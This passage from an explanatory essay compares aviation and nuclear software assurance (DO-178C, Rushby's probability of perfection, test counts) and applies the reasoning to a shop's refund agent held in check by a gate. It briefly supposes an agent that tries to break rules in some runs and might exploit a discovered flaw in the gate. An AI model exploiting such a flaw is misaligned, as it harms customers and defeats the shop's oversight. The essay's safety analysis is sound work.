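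The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Under the previous version, DO-178B, Level A software had to meet 66 objectives, Level B 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. These include reviewing requirements, testing the code and tracing each part of it back to a requirement. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, which recognises DO-178C, describes the guidance as consisting of objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, lists the same three parts.

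Aviation therefore sets failure rates for the aircraft's functions but asks for evidence that the software is correct. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, gives the usual reason, which is that engineers have no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors. DO-178C does discuss statistical models of software reliability and past service records, but the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists both under "Alternative Methods".

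This leaves a puzzle that Rushby thinks has received too little attention. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? The answer Rushby favours, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, uses the *probability of perfection*. Perfect software never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but good evidence can make it more likely. Since only imperfect software can fail,

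$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Pr(\text{imperfect}) \times \Pr(\text{failure, if imperfect}).$$

Nuclear and aviation regulators focus on different factors in this product. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in reactor protection systems is imperfect, and typically require enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so all the assurance has to come from the development process.

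Combining process evidence with failure testing could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a nuclear regulator required fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence. If the regulator also accepted process evidence that the system had less than a 10 per cent chance of being imperfect, the tests would only need to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which takes about 300 tests.

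The same reasoning applies to the refund agent's gate. Suppose the shop believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the gate has a flaw or can be bypassed, and that the agent tries to break a rule in 8 per cent of runs. The chance of a violation is then at most 0.01 × 0.08, or 0.0008. Multiplying is more defensible here than for two agents, because whether the gate is perfect doesn't vary between requests, so a difficult customer can't make a perfect gate fail.

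The 1 per cent is a degree of belief, and the result averages over two different situations. If the gate is sound, the violation rate is zero, but if it isn't, the rate could be as high as 8 per cent every month until someone notices. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in both situations, but an agent that discovered a flaw might exploit it and break rules far more often.

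This approach offers very little for the language model itself, because developers already know that the model makes mistakes. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, which leaves only the measured failure rate.

### When process evidence is enough

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for process evidence. When Rushby revised his paper, around 2012, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. The standards draw on decades of experience, and one objective can serve several purposes. For example, Level A software needs tests that are based on the requirements and thoroughly exercise the code's branches. Besides testing the code, this forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement explains. Developers would get neither of these benefits from a failure rate, even if they could measure one.

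Some duties also require a specific step, whatever the outcome. In one CXBENCH task, the bank had to tell the customer where to send written confirmation, and a low rate of wrong outcomes would not fulfil that duty.

But the record doesn't show that the process caused the safety. Rushby lists other possible causes, including thorough investigation of accidents, experienced companies and designs that change only every 10 or 20 years. The makers of language models replace them within months. Rushby also doubts that the process delivers the rate that regulators want. Several incidents suggest that recent aircraft software had failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often, which is at least a hundred times the target for catastrophic failures. (Most of these failures were far from catastrophic.)

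Almost all the failures Rushby examined came from bad requirements, and none came from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. The flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and its design allowed this, as with the shop's permitted errors. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives. They also found it hard to work out why the standard's evidence is supposed to justify its conclusions.

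Writing a safety argument, or safety case, for each system would make the reasoning explicit, but it can also go badly wrong. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Bensalem and colleagues propose certifying the parts separately, but this does not fit aviation practice. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many hazards have come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate.

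*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that standards are unlikely to require reliability measurements because they are impractical for some software. A developer who merely follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk that a measurement would have revealed. The shop would make this mistake if it got a perfect audit against R1 to R3 and measured nothing else.

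Process evidence is still useful when no one can measure the failure rate, but it doesn't justify claiming a very low one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that scientific evidence can support only fairly modest claims of reliability, and Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. For an agent that could cause a disaster, such as exposing every customer's records, a developer can report what the gate proves, which ways around it testers have tried, and the upper bound on the failure rate from testing. If that bound is too high for the potential harm, the developer can remove the agent's dangerous permission.
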